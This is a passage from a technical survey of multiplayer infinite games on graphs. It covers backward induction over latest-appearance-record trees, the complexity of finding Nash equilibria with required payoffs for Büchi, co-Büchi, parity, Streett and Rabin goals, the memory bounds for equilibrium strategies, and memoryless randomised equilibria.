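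Aminof and Rubin corrected a similar mistake by Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov, who claimed in 2004 that players need no memory in games that stop at the first loop if the winner depends only on the loop and not on where it begins. In Aminof and Rubin's counterexample, the opponent takes either a direct edge or a detour that is one step longer. The player then has the same choice on the way back and wins if the loop has even length, so she must copy her opponent's choice. She decides at the same vertex whichever route the opponent took, so she has to remember which one it was.

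### Repairing the strategies

The players can avoid the conflict by remembering the whole branch from the root to the current node. When the token moves, they add the new record to the branch. If the branch already contains that record, the token has closed a loop, and they delete everything after the record's first appearance. The player whose turn it is then makes the choice that backward induction assigned to the node at the end of the branch.

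Aminof and Rubin use the same bookkeeping, with edges in place of records, to divide an infinite play into loops. For example, suppose the token visits v, w, x, w, v and s and then goes round x, y and z forever. The first loop to be removed is w x w. This leaves v w, so the return to v closes the loop v w v, even though the token visited x in between. After that, the loop x y z x closes repeatedly. *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (2015) also removes closed loops in this way, to turn strategies for a game that stops at the first loop into strategies for an infinite game.

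With this memory, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If everyone follows them, the token moves down the tree to a leaf. The players then delete the loop from memory and repeat the same choices, so the token goes round the loop forever. The recurring set is the one used to label the leaf. Backward induction passed that label unchanged from the leaf to the root, so each player gets the utility listed for her at the root.

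Now suppose that player i alone deviates. As the token moves down the tree, her utility in the labels never rises:

- At another player's node, the owner moves to the child whose label the node took over, so player i's number stays the same.
- At her own node, the label already contains the most that any child offers her, so her number stays the same or falls.
- When the players delete a loop, they return to a node that was already on the branch, where her number is also at most the one at the root.

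Every leaf that the play reaches is therefore worth at most as much to her as the root.

Player i's payoff depends on Inf(ρ), the set of states that recur in the play ρ, which we now relate to the leaves. From some step on, every hit set is a subset of Inf(ρ), and infinitely many hit sets equal Inf(ρ). The branch's length is bounded by the number of possible records, so the players eventually delete all but finitely many of the records they add. Infinitely many of the deleted loops therefore consist only of records added after that step and contain a record whose hit set is Inf(ρ). Inf(ρ) is the largest hit set on such a loop, so the leaf that closed the loop is labelled with the utilities of Inf(ρ). Every leaf is worth at most the root value to player i, so Inf(ρ) is too, and she gains nothing by deviating.

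This last step depends on the properties of the LAR. Aminof and Rubin give a play in which every loop has even length if the decomposition starts at the first vertex, but odd length if it starts at the second. So for a goal about loop length, examining the loops one by one would not determine who wins. The largest hit set avoids this problem because the recurring set appears in infinitely many loops wherever the decomposition starts.

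In the example with vertex 0, the players now remember which history led to 340#12. After 0 2 1 2, player 2 goes out, and the payoffs are (2, 1), as computed at the root. The tree is finite, so a finite automaton can still carry out the strategies, but it may need one memory state for each non-leaf node.

The same memory also fixes Procedure 1. If the root is labeled "yes", the group can keep the token on nodes labeled "yes" whatever the others do. Every loop then closes at a leaf labeled "yes", and the recurring set belongs to the family. If the root is labeled "no", the remaining players can likewise keep the token on nodes labeled "no".

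### How long the computation takes

Paul and Simon give a running time proportional to m^(m!) for an arena with m vertices. They reason that each node has at most m children and that backward induction takes time linear in the size of the tree. For four vertices, m^(m!) is 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion.

The bound is too low for some arenas. If the arena has every possible edge, each record can be treated as a step from one order of the list to another. Every order has m steps leading in and m leading out, so a tour can take every step exactly once. A branch can therefore contain all m · m! records before one repeats. There are at least (m − 1)! to the power m! such tours, and each gives a different branch. With four vertices, this is 6²⁴, about 17,000 times the stated number. A safe upper bound on the number of leaves is m to the power m · m!, which for four vertices is 4⁹⁶, or about 6 · 10⁵⁷.

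Most arenas have fewer edges and much smaller trees. For example, the tree for the four-vertex game has seventeen nodes. Finding the root's label also doesn't require storing the whole tree. *Lasso Games* (Żyndul, 2026) uses depth-first search to evaluate games that stop at the first repeated vertex. The search keeps only the current path and one intermediate value for each level. A path in these games is at most one step longer than the number of vertices, so polynomial space is enough. In the LAR tree, however, a path may contain m · m! records, so even this method can need factorial space.

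The punishment argument gives a much faster computation, with at most one threshold game for each player and each utility level above the lowest, so at most four for the four-vertex game. Even if every set of vertices has a different utility, binary search needs at most m threshold games per vertex, so m² games per player are enough.

According to *Deciding regular games* (2024), Nerode, Remmel and Yakhnis were the first to give a competitive algorithm for two-player Muller games, with a running time proportional to m! · m · |E|. *Two new algorithms for solving Müller games and their applications* (2023) reduces this to 3ᵐ · m. Ignoring constant factors, with ten vertices (m = 10) that is 590,490 steps for one game and about 118 million for all the threshold games of two players. The running time Paul and Simon state would be a one followed by 3,628,800 zeros for the same number of vertices.

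If the payoffs depend on only a few colours, another method scales better. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* gives a bound of (cᶜ · m)⁵ for c colours and m vertices. With three colours and 100 vertices, this is about 10¹⁷, while 3ᵐ · m is about 5 · 10⁴⁹. Horn's polynomial-time algorithm applies when the input lists the winning sets explicitly, and *Deciding regular games* credits Khoussainov, Liang and Xiao with a correct proof that it works.

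Deciding the threshold games gives only the values. Writing down a full equilibrium also requires the winning strategies, which the players use to construct the play and the punishments. These strategies can also be large, but one based on the latest appearance record (LAR) needs at most m · m! memory states, far fewer than the number of nodes in a large LAR tree.

Paul and Simon present backward induction as a generic technique for solving games, but concede that its running time is "not very encouraging". Any advantage would therefore have to come from the equilibria it finds.

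### Whether backward induction finds better equilibria

Paul and Simon doubt that threats lead to efficient outcomes. They write that backward induction in finite games preserves properties such as Pareto efficiency, which means that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

This is false in general, even for very small games. Suppose player 1 can stop with payoffs (1, 0) or pass the move to player 2, who chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 2). Player 2 would choose (0, 2), so player 1 stops, although both players prefer (2, 1) to (1, 0). This is the four-vertex game with the endless alternation replaced by a third sink. It is itself a generalised Muller game, and since no loop is possible outside the sinks, the LAR tree also gives (1, 0).

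In other games, backward induction gives a better outcome than the particular equilibrium constructed from guaranteed values. In the example from *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* where both players like alternating forever best, player 1 secures her value by leaving immediately. In the LAR tree, player 2 goes in at 34#12 to close the loop, player 1 goes in at 34#21 for the same reason, and both keep doing so up to the root, which gives them the outcome they both want most. Threats can also support that outcome, so the constructed equilibrium is inefficient because of the play chosen before any threats were added.

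A stronger argument for backward induction is that it can exclude threats that would hurt the player who makes them. In the variant of the four-vertex game where player 1 likes leaving least, she can still obtain (2, 1) by threatening to leave if the token returns. In the LAR tree she would not carry out this threat, because at 34#21 leaving gives her 0 and going in gives her 1. Player 2 therefore has no reason to leave either, and the players alternate forever with payoffs (1, 2).

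This advantage is smaller than in finite games, because the end of a branch is artificial. In the original four-vertex game, player 2 goes in at 34#12 because the leaf is valued as an endless alternation. But the token then returns to 34#21, where player 1's strategy is to leave, and player 2 gets 0 instead of the 1 she could have had by going out. Going in is a mistake given that strategy, but it does not affect the Nash equilibrium, since the token never reaches 34#12 unless someone deviates. Backward induction never leaves such a mistake in a finite game, but it can here, so Paul and Simon need a separate test for subgame perfection.

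## Finding an equilibrium with required payoffs

Every generalised Muller game has an equilibrium, but one equilibrium can be worse for every player than another in the same game. Suppose player 1 can either end a game with a loss for both players or pass the token to player 2, who can end it with a win for both or a loss for both. If player 1 never passes the token and player 2 plans to choose the loss, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because passing the token would still lead to a loss and player 2 never gets to move. Both lose in this equilibrium, although the game has another in which both win.

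Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, points out that the algorithm Chatterjee and colleagues published in 2004 may compute an equilibrium in which all players lose even when there are others in which all of them win. Bouyer and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which two wireless devices repeatedly decide whether to raise their transmission power. In one family of equilibria both devices stay at power level 1 forever, and in the other both stay at level 2. A designer who wants to save energy has to ask for the first kind.

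The constrained equilibrium problem is to decide whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a stated payoff. Ummels also allows upper limits, so one can require certain players to win and certain others to lose. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium in which player 1 wins exists exactly when she has a winning strategy.

### Searching one payoff vector at a time

A play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no player passes a vertex of hers where she could guarantee more than the play gives her. Once the payoffs are fixed, this condition only says which vertices the token must avoid. That leads to a search with five steps:

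1. Solve the threshold games to find valᵢ(v) for every vertex v and its owner i.
2. Choose a payoff vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ) that meets the demand.
3. Delete every vertex whose owner i has valᵢ(v) > zᵢ.
4. In the rest of the arena, look for a strongly connected set S that the token can reach from the start and that has uᵢ(S) = zᵢ for every player i.
5. If there is such a set, stop. A lasso whose cycle visits all of S is then an equilibrium outcome. Otherwise try the next vector.

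If no vector succeeds, no equilibrium meets the demand. Suppose that player 1 must get 2 in the four-vertex game. Player 1 can guarantee 1 at vertex 1 and player 2 can guarantee 1 at vertex 2, so the search goes as follows:

| Vector z | Deleted | Recurring sets within reach | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | vertex 2 | {3} | no, {3} gives (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | nothing | {3}, {1, 2}, {4} | yes, {4} gives (2, 1) |
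| (2, 2) | nothing | {3}, {1, 2}, {4} | no, none gives (2, 2) |

The search finds the equilibrium outcome 1 2 4 4 4…, but it fails if we instead require player 2 to get a payoff of 2. Only the recurring set {1, 2} gives her that much, and it gives player 1 a payoff of 0. So for z = (0, 2), step 3 deletes the starting vertex, because player 1 can guarantee 1 there.

The search can be slow because the threshold games in step 1 may be hard to solve, or because steps 2 and 4 may have exponentially many vectors and sets to try. It needs little memory, however, because it can try one vector and one set at a time and discard those that fail.

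### A short proof that an equilibrium exists

For win/lose goals, a payoff vector simply says who wins. Ummels proved that the constrained problem is in NP if every player has a Streett goal, which means that whenever the answer is "yes", there is a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. The proof has three parts:

- a vector z that meets the demand;
- for each player i who loses under z, a set of vertices and a memoryless strategy with which the coalition beats her from all of them;
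- a strongly connected set S that the token can reach without leaving any of these sets, and in which exactly the players named by z win.

Checking the second part means fixing the coalition's moves and testing whether player i could still win. Only she has choices left, so this is a one-player Streett game, which the component-splitting method described earlier solves in polynomial time. The set for player i can safely omit some vertices from which the coalition could beat her, because omissions only make the search stricter.

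Ummels expected this result to surprise readers, since deciding whether a Streett player can win a two-player zero-sum game is coNP-complete. But an equilibrium only requires a proof that each losing player cannot force a win, not that any player can. The coalition against a Streett player has a Rabin goal, so a memoryless strategy is enough to stop that player, and such a strategy is short enough to write down as the proof.

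This argument fails for Rabin goals, because the coalition then has a Streett goal and may need a large memory. Ummels notes that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of queries to an NP oracle, even if some players have Rabin goals and others Streett goals. If all players have Rabin goals, a binary search with these queries can find the number of pairs of a player and a vertex from which that player can win. The last query tests whether a proof exists that contains winning strategies for that many pairs, together with z and S. If the proof has no strategy for a pair, the player cannot win from that vertex, because the proof already covers all the winning pairs.

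### Why choosing the winners is hard

Co-Büchi games are among the easiest two-player games to solve, but Ummels proved that the constrained problem is NP-complete when every player has a co-Büchi goal, even if the only requirement is that one particular player wins. The proof translates a Boolean formula with clauses C₁, …, Cₘ and variables x₁, …, xₙ into a game between players 0, 1, …, n.

Player 0 owns one vertex for each clause, from which she moves the token to one of the clause's literals. Each literal in each clause has its own vertex, and player i owns the vertices for xᵢ and "not xᵢ". From a literal, the token moves to the next clause, or back to the first clause after the last. From a vertex for "not xᵢ", player i can instead move the token to a sink.

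Player 0 wins if the token never ends up in the sink. Player i wins if the vertices for xᵢ are visited only finitely often, so she wins in the sink. Whenever player 0 uses "not xᵢ", player i can end the game in her own favour.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, player 0 can always move to a literal that the assignment makes true, while the other players keep the token in circulation. If xᵢ is false, the token never visits its vertices, and player i wins. If xᵢ is true, player i may lose, but the token never visits "not xᵢ", so she never has a choice. So nobody can gain by deviating, and player 0 wins.

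Conversely, take an equilibrium in which player 0 wins. Set xᵢ to true if the vertices for xᵢ recur and to false otherwise. From each clause, player 0 moves to some literal infinitely often. If this literal is xᵢ, the assignment makes it true. If it is "not xᵢ", then player i must be winning, since otherwise she would move to the sink. The vertices for xᵢ therefore do not recur, and the assignment makes "not xᵢ" true. Every clause has a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable.

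For example, the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) is satisfiable. Player 0 can use x₂ in both clauses, and player 2 loses without ever getting a choice. Adding a third clause, "not x₂", makes the formula unsatisfiable. Player 2 now gets a chance to leave in every round, so player 0 has to stop using x₂ at some point. She must then use x₁ in the first clause and "not x₁" in the second, and player 1 moves to the sink.

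This difficulty comes from choosing which of players 1 to n will win, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. The threshold games don't contribute to it, because they can be solved in polynomial time for co-Büchi goals.

### Why Büchi goals are easy

If every player has a Büchi goal, the constrained problem takes polynomial time. A larger recurring set then contains at least as many targets, so it is never worse for anyone. One can therefore start with the largest candidates and remove vertices only when necessary. Ummels's algorithm first computes, for each player, the vertices from which she can force a win. If the demand requires some players to lose, it deletes their targets from the arena. It then works as follows:

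1. Split what is left of the arena into its strongly connected components, and ignore those without an edge.
2. For each component C, list the players who have no target in C. They lose in C and in every subset of C.
3. If one of them is required to win, discard C.
4. Otherwise, delete from C every vertex from which a listed player could force a win. An equilibrium in which she loses cannot pass through it.
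5. If step 4 deleted something, go back to step 1 with the remaining vertices of C.
6. If it deleted nothing, C is the recurring set of an equilibrium that meets the demand. This equilibrium exists from every vertex from which the token can reach C without passing a vertex where a listed player could force a win.

In one example arena, player 1 owns vertices a and b, player 2 owns c, and t is a sink. The token can move back and forth between a and b and between b and c, and player 2 can also move it from c to t. Player 1's target is a and player 2's is t. Player 1 must win in the equilibrium.

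The components are {a, b, c} and {t}. The algorithm discards {t} because player 1 has no target in it. Player 2 has no target in {a, b, c}, but she can win from c by moving to t, so step 4 deletes c and leaves {a, b}. Player 2 cannot force a win from a or b, because player 1 can keep the token away from c, so alternating between a and b is an equilibrium outcome from either vertex. Player 1 does not win in any equilibrium from c.

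Each time the algorithm returns to step 1, it works on a smaller set of vertices, and the sets from different components do not overlap, so it returns at most |V| times. The same method does not work for co-Büchi goals, because a player can benefit when the recurring set shrinks. In the game built from a formula, players 1 to n all lose if the whole component containing the clauses and literals recurs, and many different ways of shrinking it help different players. According to Ummels, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if any number of players have Büchi goals and only a fixed number have co-Büchi goals.

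### Few players, and the effect of fast algorithms for parity games

When there are few players, one can try every choice of winners. Ummels measures the effort by d, the number of players whose payoffs the requirements leave open. There are 2ᵈ payoff vectors to try, which is 1,024 for ten such players and more than a billion for thirty.

For parity goals, testing one vector takes polynomial time once the guaranteed values are known. A player wins if, for every odd priority that recurs, some higher even priority also recurs. This is a Streett goal with one pair for each odd priority. Losing is also a Streett goal, with "odd" and "even" exchanged. Together, the requirements of a vector z form a single Streett goal, so testing z means checking whether some play in the remaining arena satisfies that goal. This is again a one-player Streett game.

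In 2008, computing the guaranteed values was the slow step because nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. Ummels could only show that the problem with a bounded d is in UP ∩ coUP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers each have a unique short proof. He proved that it can be solved in polynomial time for special classes of parity games, such as those with a bounded number of priorities or those on graphs of bounded tree width. He also noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would extend this result to all of them.

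The algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai reported in November 2026 supplies this missing piece. So does the algorithm in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), which solves a mean-payoff game with k random vertices in N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations, where N measures the size of the arena. This is polynomial when k is fixed, and the case k = 0 covers the mean-payoff games that parity games translate into.

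For parity goals, the constrained problem now takes polynomial time whenever the number of players is fixed. In general, the running time is 2ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of players whose result the demand leaves open. If the demand specifies exactly who wins and who loses, then d = 0 and the running time is polynomial for any number of players. For example, one can decide in polynomial time whether all players can win together.

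The other bounds do not change. The problem remains NP-complete for parity goals with an unlimited number of players, because it is already NP-hard for the special case of co-Büchi goals, and that hardness does not come from the threshold games. It also remains NP-complete for Streett goals, even with two players, and PSPACE-complete for general Muller goals.

### Hard threshold games make hard constrained problems

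Ummels proves the result for two-player Streett games using much the same arena as Grädel's reduction for Rabin games, where one player chooses literals and the other chooses clauses. One player wins every play, and the other wins if, for each variable, both literals recur or neither does. An equilibrium in which this second player loses exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A more general construction turns any threshold game into a constrained problem. To decide whether player 1 can guarantee k against player 2 from a vertex v, we add a new starting vertex where player 1 can move the token either to v or to a new sink. Player 1 gets k − 1 at the sink, and player 2 wins only there. If we require player 2 to win, the token must go to the sink, and player 1 has no profitable deviation exactly when she cannot guarantee k from v. A constrained problem with two players is therefore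 at least as hard as deciding that a player cannot guarantee a threshold.

This explains most of the entries in the next table, which gives the complexity of deciding whether an equilibrium exists in which certain players win. For reachability and safety goals, Alluwaym and colleagues list the problem as NP-complete.

| Each player's goal is | Any number of players | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| an explicit list of vertex sets | polynomial time | polynomial time |
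| a Büchi target | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| a co-Büchi target | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| a reachability or safety goal | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| given by parity priorities | NP-complete | polynomial time since November 2026 |
| given by Streett pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| given by Rabin pairs | NP-hard and coNP-hard, polynomial time with an NP oracle | coNP-hard, polynomial time with an NP oracle |
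| a list of colour sets, a formula, a circuit or a Zielonka DAG | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Reachability goals are harder than Büchi goals because the token may have to visit many targets on the way to its final cycle. Turning reachability goals into Büchi goals requires the product described earlier, which can be exponentially larger than the arena. Ummels cites a proof by Chatterjee and colleagues that it is NP-hard to decide whether all players can win together in a reachability game. For Büchi and parity goals, the same question can be answered in polynomial time.

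Explicit lists are easy for a different reason. When the input lists, for each player, every set that gives her more than 0, together with its utility, Horn's algorithm solves the threshold games in polynomial time. If the demand requires more than 0 for some player, the recurring set S must be on her list, so one can try each entry, look up what the other players get from it, delete the vertices that the resulting vector z rules out, and check whether S is strongly connected and reachable. If the demand is 0 for everyone, any equilibrium meets it. This method is mainly useful in arenas with few possible recurring sets, where the lists are short.

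### Rankings of several Büchi targets

A player can also have several Büchi targets and rank plays by which targets recur. Bouyer and colleagues determined the complexity for many such rankings in games where players may move simultaneously. Their algorithms also apply to turn-based games, which are a special case, but some problems become easier when players take turns.

Ummels states his algorithm for Büchi goals, but it extends to every monotonic ranking that a utility function represents, because it relies only on the fact that a larger recurring set is never worse for anyone. In a component C, player i gets uᵢ(C), and she cannot get more in any subset of C. If this is less than her required payoff, the algorithm discards C. Otherwise it deletes the vertices whose owners can guarantee more than they get from C, and repeats on what remains. If there are no such vertices, it checks whether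 the token can reach C through vertices whose owners cannot guarantee more than C gives them. If the token cannot, it cannot reach a suitable subset of C either, because a subset gives no player more than C does and so rules out at least the same vertices.

The running time then depends only on how hard it is to compute the guaranteed values. The next table distinguishes demands that set only lower limits from those that also set upper limits.

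| The player ranks plays by | Can she guarantee k? | Lower limits only | Upper limits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest index of a recurring target | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| inclusion | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| whether all her targets recur | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| the lexicographic order | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
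| the number of recurring targets | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| a monotonic Boolean circuit | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| an arbitrary Boolean circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The first column and the rows for the highest index and for inclusion come from Bouyer and colleagues. The remaining polynomial entries follow from the extended algorithm. The hardness results for counting and for circuits follow from the construction with the new sink. For counting, the sink only needs to belong to k − 1 of player 1's targets.

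For monotonic rankings, the problem is always in NP. A union of sets that satisfy "at least k" also satisfies it, so if the coalition can hold a player below k, it can do so with a memoryless strategy. These strategies are again part of a short proof.

Upper limits make a difference because there may be several ways to keep a player below her best result. A player with a single target can be made to lose by deleting that target, but if she wins only when three targets all recur, one has to choose which of the three to avoid, and the choices for different players interact. The problem is NP-hard by a reduction from satisfiability. The arena has a vertex for each literal of a formula and all possible edges, and a player who is indifferent between all plays makes every move. For each variable, one player wins if at least one of its two literals recurs, and she must win. Another player wins if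 both recur, and she must lose. For each clause, a further player wins if the negations of all its literals recur, and she must lose. A play meets these demands exactly when the recurring literals form a satisfying assignment. The lexicographic order has the same difficulty, since its top level also requires all targets to recur.

### Whether coin tosses help

If all limits are 0 or 1 and the goals are win/lose, players can meet with pure strategies any demand that they can meet with randomised ones. Ummels's proof starts from an equilibrium in randomised strategies. With probability one, each player either wins or never passes a vertex from which she could force a win, since otherwise she would gain by switching to a winning strategy there. Also with probability one, the players who must win do win and those who must lose do lose. Since there are finitely many of these conditions, some play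 satisfies them all. Threats to punish any player who deviates then make this play the outcome of an equilibrium in pure strategies.

The result fails for payoff limits strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose player 1 always wins and chooses between two sinks, only one of which is winning for player 2. Player 1 can give player 2 any probability of winning by tossing a suitably weighted coin, but without a coin that probability is either 0 or 1.

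When rankings have more than two levels, some whole-number payoff requirements can be met only by randomizing. For example, an indifferent third player might choose between two sinks that give the first two players payoffs of (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the third player flips a fair coin, the first two each get an expected payoff of 1, but every equilibrium in pure strategies gives one of them 0.

### Total welfare and Pareto-optimal equilibria

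A designer may want the equilibrium with the highest total utility instead of setting limits for each player. The sizes of the utilities then matter, not only their order. In the four-vertex game, the equilibrium with payoffs (2, 1) has the highest total of any play. If player 2 valued endless alternation at 10 instead of 2, the equilibria would be the same, but alternating would have the highest total, 10.

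For Büchi goals and the other monotonic rankings whose guaranteed values take polynomial time to compute, the component algorithm also finds the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. We run it with no demands and keep every component that it accepts and that the token can reach. These components do not overlap, so there are at most |V| of them. The recurring set of any equilibrium lies inside one of them, because the algorithm never deletes a vertex of such a set. Each player gets at least as much from the whole component as from the recurring set, so one of these components gives the highest total, and every Pareto-optimal equilibrium payoff also comes from one of them.

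For co-Büchi goals, deciding whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of winners is NP-complete. Hardness follows from a small change to Ummels's game for a formula with n variables, which adds n players who own no vertices and have the same goal as player 0. Exactly n players win if the token ends up in the sink; otherwise player 0 and all the new players win, which makes at least n + 1. An equilibrium with at least n + 1 winners therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

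If one can solve the constrained problem, it is easier to find an equilibrium that is only Pareto-optimal among the equilibria. The procedure starts with the payoffs of any equilibrium and checks, for each player in turn, whether another equilibrium gives her more and nobody less. If one does, the procedure continues from its payoffs. Each improvement raises the total payoff, so with n players who each either win or lose, there are at most n improvements, and finding each takes at most n checks. The result may not have the highest total. For example, if only player 1 wins in one equilibrium and only players 2 and 3 win in another, the procedure can stop at the first.

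An equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal among all plays may not exist, as in the variant of the four-vertex game with a third sink. For parity goals, one can test in polynomial time whether a given equilibrium has this stronger property. The test is to solve a one-player Streett game for each losing player, which determines whether some play lets her win together with all the current winners.

### Software

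The programs PRALINE and EVE search for pure-strategy equilibria in games on graphs. Romain Brenguier presented PRALINE in 2013, and Julian Gutierrez, Muhammad Najib, Giuseppe Perelli and Michael Wooldridge presented EVE in 2018. Both programs allow simultaneous moves, with turn-based games as a special case.

PRALINE takes games in which each player's payoff is her highest recurring priority, as in the four-vertex game. The program can construct equilibrium strategies and lets the user play against them.

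EVE takes as input a module for each player, which together describe the system, and a linear temporal logic formula for each player's goal. It translates the problem into parity games. It can check whether an equilibrium exists, and whether some or every equilibrium satisfies a further formula. To require that particular players win, one can use the conjunction of their goals as this formula. Each player has a single goal that is either achieved or not, so EVE cannot directly represent a three-level ranking like those in the four-vertex game.

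## How much memory equilibrium strategies need

Players may need memory both to follow the agreed play and to recognise a deviation and punish whoever made it. On Grädel's path of three vertices, a single player who wants to keep visiting all three has to remember which end she visited last, even though nobody else could deviate. In the four-vertex game, following the play 1 2 4 4 4… takes no memory, because the players never have to make different moves from the same vertex. Player 1 still needs one bit of memory to make this play an equilibrium outcome, because she moves to vertex 2 at first but must leave if player 2 sends the token back.

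Coin tosses cannot replace this bit. Suppose both players use memoryless strategies, possibly randomised, and the token starts at vertex 1. If player 2 goes out with positive probability, player 1's only best reply is always to go in, which gives her 2 for certain, but then player 2 would rather never go out. So in any equilibrium player 2 always goes in, and player 1 must leave with positive probability to avoid getting 0. If that probability were less than 1, the token could reach vertex 2, where player 2 would gain by going out. The only memoryless equilibrium therefore has player 1 leaving at once, with payoffs (1, 0).

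### Adding up the memory states

The players never follow the agreed play and punish someone at the same time, so the total number of memory states they need is at most the sum of the numbers needed for each task. If an equilibrium outcome in an arena with n ≥ 2 vertices has recurring set S, the players can instead take a direct path to S and then repeat a closed tour of S, using only vertices that the original play visits. This lasso-shaped play gives every player the same payoff and is also an equilibrium outcome. The tour needs fewer than n steps from each vertex of S to the next, so n² memory states are enough to track the position on the lasso.

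If the token leaves the lasso, the position it left from determines who moved it. The others then only have to keep this player i from getting more than the lasso would have given her. A single coalition strategy does this wherever she deviated. If it needs Mᵢ memory states, each player needs at most n² + M₁ + M₂ + … states, with one term for each player.

For parity and Streett goals, the coalition can punish without memory, so Mᵢ = 1, and two players on ten vertices need at most 102 states each. For general rankings, a coalition strategy based on the latest appearance record has up to 36,288,000 states on ten vertices. Each of the two players then needs at most about 73 million states, which can be stored in 27 bits.

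### The bounds of Le Roux and Pauly

The transfer theorem in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* also covers many preferences that depend on early events, and its memory bound is correspondingly larger. Suppose that m bits are enough to win any threshold game that can arise, and that a finite automaton sorts the histories into k classes, such that a player compares continuations in the same way after any two histories in a class. For a set A of players, there is an equilibrium in which each player needs at most

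|A| · (m + 2 log₂ k) + 1 bits.

For rankings of recurring sets, the class of a history is simply its last vertex, so k is the number of vertices. The parts of the formula have the following origins:

- A player needs m bits to run the strategy that currently secures her guaranteed value.
- She needs log₂ k bits for the class of the current history.
- She needs another log₂ k bits to store which strategy she is using, because she may switch when her guaranteed value rises.
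- The factor |A| arises because each player also simulates everyone else's strategy. This tells her which move to expect, so she notices when someone deviates.
- The last bit records whether anyone has deviated. After a deviation, the players no longer need the simulations and can use the same memory for the punishment.

With two players, ten vertices and strategies based on the latest appearance record, m is 26 and log₂ k rounds up to 4, so the bound is 69 bits. The lasso construction needs 27 bits because no player has to simulate the strategies that produced the play.

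The extended version of *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* assumes that k fixed strategies of T bits each are enough for the threshold games, and that an automaton with D bits can detect when a given strategy is optimal. These assumptions replace the requirement that the histories fall into classes. The bound becomes |A| · (kD + kT + log₂ k) + 1 bits, because each player runs all k strategies and all k detectors in parallel.

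Both versions need one memory limit that works for every threshold. To show why, Le Roux and Pauly describe a one-player game. The player gets the long-run average of the weights she collects if she visits a vertex g infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. She collects weight 1 each time she goes round a loop elsewhere. For any t < 1, she can get more than t with finite memory by going round the loop often enough between visits to g, but she needs more memory as t approaches 1. No finite-memory strategy is best, so the game has no finite-memory equilibrium. With infinite memory, she can get exactly 1 by making each stay on the loop longer than the last. This problem cannot arise with recurring sets, because a ranking of them has only finitely many thresholds.

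### Memoryless equilibria with coin tosses

Alluwaym and colleagues asked in July 2026 which goals allow equilibria without memory. They showed that a win/lose game has an equilibrium in memoryless randomised strategies if each player has a reachability goal, a safety goal or a 0-2 Muller objective. In a 0-2 Muller objective, each winning set has only winning subsets or only winning supersets. Büchi and co-Büchi goals are special cases of such objectives. The equilibrium works from every starting vertex and is subgame perfect, and each player wins with probability 0 or 1.

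The algorithm that finds this equilibrium gradually settles the vertices. To settle a vertex means to fix its owner's move there and record which players win from it. The algorithm applies these rules until no unsettled vertex remains:

1. If the owner of an unsettled vertex can move to a settled vertex from which she wins, she does so.
2. If an unsettled vertex has only one edge left and it leads to a settled vertex, the owner takes it.
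3. If an unsettled vertex has several edges and one leads to a settled vertex from which the owner loses, delete that edge.
4. If no unsettled vertex has an edge to a settled one, choose a strongly connected component C that no remaining edge leaves, and consider what happens if everyone in C moves at random. If some player would lose, but could win from part of C by changing only her own moves, fix her winning moves there and delete her other edges. If there is no such player, everyone in C moves at random permanently, which settles C.

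Every rule settles a vertex or deletes an edge, so the algorithm soon finishes. The whole computation takes polynomial time.

Random moves work well in rule 4 because the token then visits every vertex of C infinitely often, with probability one. If C contains a winning set whose supersets all win, the player wins because C is also a winning set. A player who loses can therefore hope only for a set whose subsets all win, so she has to keep the token in a safe region. If she can do this when the others move at random, she can do it whatever they do inside C, since random play eventually includes every move they could make. Deleting more of their edges later does not hurt her, because the recurring set can only shrink.

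For example, suppose that player 1 of the four-vertex game wins only in {4} and player 2 wins only in {1, 2}. The algorithm first determines the outcome at each sink. Player 1 would lose by moving to vertex 3, and player 2 would lose by moving to vertex 4, so rule 3 deletes both edges. Vertices 1 and 2 now form a component that the token cannot leave, and it alternates between them forever. Player 2 wins, and player 1 cannot gain by moving to vertex 3 because she would lose there too.

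The result does not extend to the original rankings, which have three levels. In the only memoryless equilibrium from vertex 1, player 1 always goes out and player 2 always goes in. From vertex 2, these strategies give player 2 a payoff of 0, although she could get 1 by going out. So no memoryless profile, with or without coin tosses, is an equilibrium from both vertices.

### A ring of six players

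Even with win/lose goals, the players may need the coin tosses. In an example by Alluwaym and colleagues, six players a, b, c, d, e and f sit in a circle in this order, and at each step the player holding the token passes it to one of her neighbours. A player's neighbourhood is her own vertex and the two next to it. Players a, c and e each want the token to leave their own neighbourhood infinitely often, while b, d and f each want it to stay in theirs from some point on.

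Suppose everyone always passes the token in one fixed direction. Up to rotation and reflection, there are two cases:

- **Players a, c and e all pass clockwise, to b, d and f.** Each of b, d and f must then hand the token back to win. From a, the token alternates between a and b, so a loses. She would win by passing to f instead, because the token would then alternate between f and e, and e is outside her neighbourhood.
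- **Players a and c both pass to b, and e passes to f.** Player f must hand the token back to e. If d passes to e, then b returns the token to either a or c, who loses but could win by turning away from b, since the token would end up alternating between e and f. If d passes to c, then e loses by alternating with f, but she could win by passing to d.

Therefore, for at least one starting vertex, some player can gain by changing strategy. Adding a seventh player who starts the game by giving the token to any of the six also rules out subgame-perfect equilibria. The example does not rule out a Nash equilibrium in fixed directions from one particular vertex.

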